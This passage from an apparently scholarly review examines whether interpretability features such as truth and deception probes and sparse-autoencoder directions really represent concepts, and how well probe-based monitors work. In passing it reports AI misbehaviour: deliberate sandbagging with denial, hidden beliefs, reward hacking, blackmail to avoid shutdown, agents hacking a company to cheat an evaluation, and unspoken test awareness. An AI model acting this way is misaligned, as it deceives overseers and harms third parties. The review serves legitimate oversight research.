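Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute more of the probes' failure on negation to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. They also checked that probes can't create a truth direction by themselves. On a model with random weights, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

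More capable models probably represent truth more consistently, but Bao and colleagues probed only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, they probed layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found g and q equally strong in the instruction-trained version. The formula predicts chance-level accuracy where g and q are equally strong, so the mixed result for this model may reflect the choice of layer.

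The mixture account doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the late layers of LLaMA 30b, where g should have been dominant, or why adding some negated examples didn't help much. That model or their more varied statements may have made the task harder, but nobody seems to have determined which.

### "And", "or" and "if"

Truth probes trained on simple statements usually work on conjunctions too. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues' probes beat chance on both conjunctions and disjunctions for all six topics, but did better on conjunctions for three of them. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on fourteen other datasets, including conjunctions and disjunctions. The probes generalized, but the best layer differed between models, and in Gemma-2-9B only a probe that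 accounted for polarity gave stable results.

These scores are weaker evidence of logical structure than they seem. Suppose a direction just counts how many parts of a sentence are true:

| Parts | Count | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | True | True |
| One true | 1 | False | True |
| Neither true | 0 | False | False |

A direction that only counts the true parts of a sentence would get a perfect AUROC on both the "and" dataset and the "or" dataset, because in each one every true sentence has more true parts than every false one. It would do so even though it ignores the difference between the two words. A better test would mix the datasets and use sentences with exactly one true part. These are false with "and" and true with "or", but a counting direction would give them the same reading.

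Conditionals are harder to test because the first part changes how one should judge the second. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in water, followed by the hypothesis that the children are wet. Probe readings for the hypothesis generally changed in response to the premise and its negation, but they also changed in response to unrelated premises and strings of random characters, which should have had no effect.

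Schouten and colleagues then moved the premise's hidden state along the truth direction, and the reading for the hypothesis shifted too. This experiment comes closer to the combination condition than the other experiments on truth, because it sets the truth of one statement and checks another that depends on it. However, they measured the effect with the same direction they used to intervene, so the result doesn't show that the model's answers would change correctly.

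Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, probed sentences of the form "Given x, P" in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They compared the probabilities for x, P and the conditional with the nearest set that obeys the rules of a three-valued logic. Few of the original sets were exactly coherent, but the adjustment needed to make them so was typically small, with medians of 0.015 to 0.062 in the three subject areas.

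Dies and colleagues trained the probe for conditionals on labels that follow the same logic, so some of the coherence may come from the labels. A harder test would be to train a probe on simple statements and apply it unchanged to conditionals. Still, the readings did predict behaviour. Dies and colleagues call a belief stable if its probability stays high given the other things the model accepts. In 83 percent of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more than stabler ones with similar probabilities when a user kept challenging the model.

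### Where one direction stops working

Probes do poorly on statements that require counting, even when the facts are familiar. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained on single facts transferred badly to these. Training on a version with only two cities didn't help. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city statements, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on them directly. Performance began to fall with lists of three cities. Arithmetic showed the same pattern, with probes trained on sums with two operations scoring below 0.65 on sums with three.

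A probe trained on the five-city statements could classify them as true or false fairly well, so the model had the information but didn't store it along the same direction. This favors the first explanation, that the model had no single linear variable for truth at the layers and tokens tested. Even for simple facts, asking "Is the following correct?" before the statement produced truth directions almost perpendicular to the original ones.

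A study of how truth directions arise suggests one reason for such limits. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements. The model first memorized individual facts, then learned to separate true from false because this helped it predict what came next. This process does not require a model to represent the results of counting along the same direction as remembered facts.

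Researchers can get better coverage by training on more varied data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, did so with more than 40 datasets and took the improvement as a sign that a universal direction may exist. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialized directions exist side by side. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

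- Sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user.
- Lying against expectations, in which the user asks for false statements, so that a true statement counts as the lie.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. But it can't be a pure truth probe, because one of the datasets labels true statements as lies. It may track something like honesty, or combine several variables.

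Despite its uniformity, the general direction also failed a steering test. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the specialized directions made correct answers to factual questions more likely relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction made them less likely. The effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions found with facts.

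### Detecting deception

Deception probes can fail for the same reason as early truth probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a game in which a model answers truthfully in one role and deceptively in another. In the truthful role, the correct answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, just as truth and q always agree in affirmative statements. When the model deceived, probes trained in the truthful role tracked the correct answer in middle layers, but their predictions reversed in later layers. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

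A probe can also fail by detecting the instruction to lie instead of the lie. In the same game, probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not rank actual lies consistently. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares lies that models tell on request with lies they tell unprompted, and finds that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always coincide. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for particular kinds of deception.

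A change in format seems to be less of a problem. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain text still ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format, with scores of 0.92 and 0.99 in two models. However, the paper warns that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), the broadest recent test, evaluated four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, after checking for the belief in the models' written reasoning. The three detectors that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models. The fourth, a judge that read the written reasoning,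 still reached 82 percent balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), published four months later, is more optimistic and reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model never puts into words. One of its tests used a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose and to deny it. The probe's score on these denials rose from 63 to 93 percent when the conversation already contained an example of the model's deliberately poor work. The probe may therefore depend partly on such examples, which won't always be present in the conversations being monitored.

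Researchers could also use these models to test whether deception probes give logically consistent results. They could train a probe on simple lies, then ask the model questions about its hidden goal that call for answers with "not", "or" and "if". A probe that tracks whether the model believes what it says should classify "I answered as well as I could" and "I did not hold anything back" the same way.

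## Claims that need less than systematicity

A company that monitors a model for sabotage may not care whether its probe reads a single truth variable, as long as the alarm goes off at the right times. Few features in the experiments so far fully meet the range and combination conditions, so one can fairly object that the standard is too strict for practical work. Whether it is too strict depends on the claim. When researchers say that a feature represents something, they may mean any of four things:

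| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Activity along the feature tracks the concept. | Correct readings on new inputs, including near misses |
| Lever | Changing the feature moves the model's behaviour in the intended direction. | A larger effect than equal changes in other directions, with the output still coherent |
| Model variable | The feature plays a defined role in a computation. | Swaps on held-out inputs give the outputs that a high-level causal model predicts, and the model uses the same feature in ordinary runs |
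| Concept | The feature keeps this role across values and combinations. | The range and combination conditions |

Network Q's feature for x is a model variable for the numbers 1 to 5, but it isn't a concept in this sense because it fails at 8.

A unit can be a detector without being a lever, or the reverse. In the network with the dormant pathway, unit a is a perfect detector because it always equals x, but changing it does not affect the output. Unit d is a lever because raising it by 1 adds 2 to the output, but it detects nothing because it is 0 on every ordinary input.

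### Good detectors can be poor levers

Large models show the same gap, which Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas called the "predict/control discrepancy" in 2024. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested four interpretability methods by turning features up and reading what the model wrote. Turning up a feature for references to Paris, for example, should produce more mentions of Paris. Success varied between features and between models, and turning features up often made the text less coherent. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

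Much of the other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state h as a combination of a few features. They compute a list of feature activations a, most of them zero, and rebuild the hidden state from it as ĥ:

a = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec·a + b_dec

Each feature has one direction for reading, in W_enc, and another for writing, in W_dec. Researchers, or a language model they use, usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, so the name describes what the feature detects.

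*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored detection and steering separately. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, and a language model wrote example texts containing each concept. The detection test included near misses, which were texts that used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0.

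Subtracting the average hidden state without the concept from the average with it gave one of the best detectors. It was a much weaker lever, as these steering scores for the model with 9 billion weights show:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of averages | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.19 | 0.14 |

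Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detection either. Prompting is a fair comparison for someone who wants to control a model, but the scores are weaker evidence about causes, because a feature may have a real effect on the output and still score badly if the text loses fluency.

Steering results also depend heavily on the method. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced a new way to train steering directions, which improved scores on the same kind of concepts in models with 2 to 27 billion weights. According to *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), hundreds of concepts that seem impossible to steer can be steered after small changes in which tokens and layers supply the steering vector. So when a steering test fails, the researchers may just have taken the vector from the wrong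 tokens or layers.

### Features for reading and features for writing

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a partial explanation for the poor results with sparse autoencoders. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its writing direction most favours when passed straight to the model's final step:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list.
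- The output score measures how far the model's preference for a token on the list rises when researchers turn the feature up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

The two scores were rarely high for the same feature. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl with messy hair.

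High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. This makes sense because early layers process the words the model has read and late layers choose the next one. Features in the middle layers usually scored low on both. Some of these may be intermediate steps in a computation. If so, both tests would miss the features most likely to be model variables.

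Keeping only features with high output scores raised the steering scores in the larger model to 0.55 at layer 20 and 0.47 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. But their own unfiltered features already scored 0.29 and 0.39, well above the figures in *AxBench*, so filtering accounts for only part of the gain. The filtered averages also seem to leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, which somewhat favors the filtered features in the comparison with other methods.

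Two features that look alike can have different effects. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a model is asked to name the colour of grass in one word. Two features are active on the prompt, and both respond to text about green and favour words for green. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second changes nothing. The second feature connects to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When researchers ask for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

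Changing either feature can change the answer, but only for certain questions. Someone who called either one "the green feature" would predict effects that don't occur. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the feature that would change the answer in each of ten groups of similar-looking candidates. Given the texts that activate each feature, it scored 0.46 on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and a random ranking averages 0.5. When it was also told which later features each candidate connects to, its score improved to 0.38. The experiment was small and preliminary, but it suggests that the usual way of naming features, from the texts that activate them, is barely better than guessing at predicting which of several similar features will change the answer.

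The difference matters for safety work. Anthropic also tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Turning up one of them made the model do so, while turning up the others had no effect.

### How closely are interpretability and steering linked?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for a general relationship between how interpretable a sparse autoencoder is and how well it steers a model. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the *AxBench* score.

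The rank correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54. At the four least sparse levels it ranged from 0.18 down to −0.22, and none of these values was statistically distinguishable from zero.

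These figures compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether the most interpretable features within a single autoencoder are also the best for steering. Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's predictions for the next token. This raised steering scores by about half compared with selection by output score, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. The disappearance may be partly statistical, because selecting features for strong effects leaves less variation in steering to explain.

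A more direct test is to check whether steering vectors match the features labelled with the concepts they target. Shukla did this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026) for 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of a small Gemma model. Shukla decomposed each steering vector into sparse autoencoder features and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4 percent of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly orthogonal to the matching features. Some of the others aligned with autoencoder features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

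Shukla's result is good evidence that steering vectors and autoencoders find different things, but it doesn't show which of them, if either, finds the model's own variable. Steering vectors may change behaviour without using the model's representation of the concept. But the autoencoders could equally have missed that representation, given how poorly they detected concepts in *AxBench*. They may also split a concept over many features, as they did in Mueller and colleagues' experiments with tense and sentiment, so that no single feature is the right one to recover.

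### Passing both tests for the wrong reason

A direction may not represent the concept it is named after, even if it works for both detection and steering. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions for correctness, safety and social bias mostly track how probable the model finds an answer. They group all the continuations that lead to the same answer into an "answer basin". If the continuations of a maths problem that end in 12 have a total probability of 0.7, the basin for 12 has a mass of 0.7.

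Models usually give correct answers higher probability, so a probe trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones could learn probability instead of correctness. To distinguish the two, Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of answers from four models and three datasets, always giving the correct answer the positive label. The model assigned much higher probability to the correct answer in one version of the training data and to the wrong answer in the other.

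A simple baseline picks the answer whose tokens have the highest average probability under the model. On the same test questions, the first probe beat this baseline in all twelve settings, and the second did worse than the baseline in all twelve. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example, also learned to pick correct answers and beat the baseline on two of the datasets.

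Steering followed the same pattern. In a small Gemma model, a single vector built to favour correct answers pushed the model further towards whichever answer it already leaned towards, correct or wrong.

A correctness probe that tracks the probability of an answer may be useful for catching dishonesty, since that probability arguably reflects what the model takes to be true. It can't catch confident mistakes, though, and the argument is much less convincing for safety, since a model may well give an unsafe answer a high probability without "believing" that it is safe. The conflicting examples serve the same purpose as the combination condition. They pair correct answers with low probabilities, which is rare in ordinary data, and so show whether the direction follows correctness or probability.

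### The case for practical standards

Many people who build interpretability tools have decided that they can't wait for full explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now measures methods by how well they do on practical tasks, such as finding the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

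Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to mainly seek a full account of a model's mechanisms, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so they are harder to monitor from their text alone. Another is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to find out why.

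Some of the resulting tools already seem useful. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reported probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, or earning a high score by cheating at its task. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

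A monitor can be valuable if it is reliable on the inputs it receives in use, which a developer can measure directly. It does not need a feature that works at every value and in every combination. A successful reconstruction shows what information the model's activity contains, which is enough for a detector.

Practical standards still need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. For any correctness probe, a good alternative to test would be that the direction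 tracks answer probability.

The practical programme also needs more than detectors. Explaining why a model misbehaved requires a causal claim, because a feature can be active during an incident without contributing to it. For example, the hex-code feature is active when the model names the colour of grass but doesn't contribute to the answer. One of Google DeepMind's suggested tasks is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A team that predicts these changes well has some evidence that its explanation works in new cases.

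### Monitors and unfamiliar inputs

The strongest reply to the case for lower standards is that a monitor matters most on inputs unlike those it was built on. If one conversation in 10,000 contains sabotage, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 percent of the time, so high average accuracy is almost no evidence that a monitor will catch sabotage.

Those cases may also be unlike anything in the monitor's training data. Goodfire describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Few developers would have had a similar example to train on. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly because models can do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations.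 A method that works only on familiar text misses much of that original purpose.

Some evidence suggests that this is a real problem. Deception probes did much worse on models trained to conceal a belief, and correctness probes lost much of their accuracy when only the currency sign in a question changed. Lindsey's team says its tools for translating model activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

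The reply justifies testing monitors on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't establish that every monitor must meet the range and combination conditions. Those conditions concern what happens when researchers set a feature, whereas a monitor only reads it. A monitor needs a feature that the model can't avoid activating when it misbehaves. Setting a feature could reliably make the model deceive even if the model can also deceive without it. Developers therefore have to look for misbehaviour that occurs without the feature, for instance by suppressing it and checking whether the model can still deceive. Systematicity still helps to a limited extent, because if a feature keeps its role in new combinations, developers have better reason to expect its readings to mean the same thing in a new kind of incident.

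### Heuristics instead of variables

The standard might also seem too strict because models may not contain many systematic variables. They could instead rely on many narrow rules of thumb, each of which works in some cases. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a personal essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defends the related view that networks represent many things as directions, but probably not everything.

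A network could know how knights move thanks to a collection of circuits and heuristics, with no feature for the rule. This claim rests on an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board, but still has to work out the next move from it. Explaining this step with a further inner representation only postpones the question, so at some point the player must simply be disposed to do the right thing. Knowledge in this sense is looser than Davies's tacit knowledge, which requires a common cause behind all the moves that follow the rule.

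Some networks in earlier experiments fit this description. The transformer that learned to follow chains of assignments also kept its old shortcut for answers on the first line. Lake and Baroni's network seems to have learned a separate skill for each number of repetitions.

If a model works like this, claims about general variables will rightly fail the range and combination conditions. The standard only requires researchers not to describe a heuristic as a general rule, so it doesn't assume that networks are systematic. Researchers can instead make and test a narrower claim, such as "this feature picks the number on the first line when the program has about 16 lines". The hard part is finding the limits of each heuristic, because the model's behaviour is least predictable where it switches from one heuristic to another.

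### Does "feature" name one kind of thing?

Sceptics can go further and doubt that there is a definite set of features to find. People use "feature" to mean a property of the text, a direction that changes behaviour, an entry in a sparse autoencoder, or a step in a computation. These are often not the same thing. The essay gives the example of a counter in a program's loop, which may be essential to the computation without matching anything in the input or output. It is also unclear what would make a feature simple. A model could have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both.

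The essay argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, and that this use may vary. Its author studied how small models match verbs to nouns and found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Over a wider range of text, many of these features responded most strongly to something more specific. Naming them by their strongest activations would have missed their grammatical role.

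Larger autoencoders may make this worse. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes separately. Six features would be enough to describe them, but an autoencoder with more features than it needs might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. The essay compares this to Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives every number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

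A list of nine cases can still help someone check how a model treats each one, and it would correctly describe a model that had memorized nine objects. To test whether a model has done this, researchers can leave green triangles out of the localization data, then set the colour to green and the shape to triangle. If the model responds across varied prompts as it does to a real green triangle, it can use colour and shape as separate variables, even if an autoencoder has a feature for every colour-shape pair.
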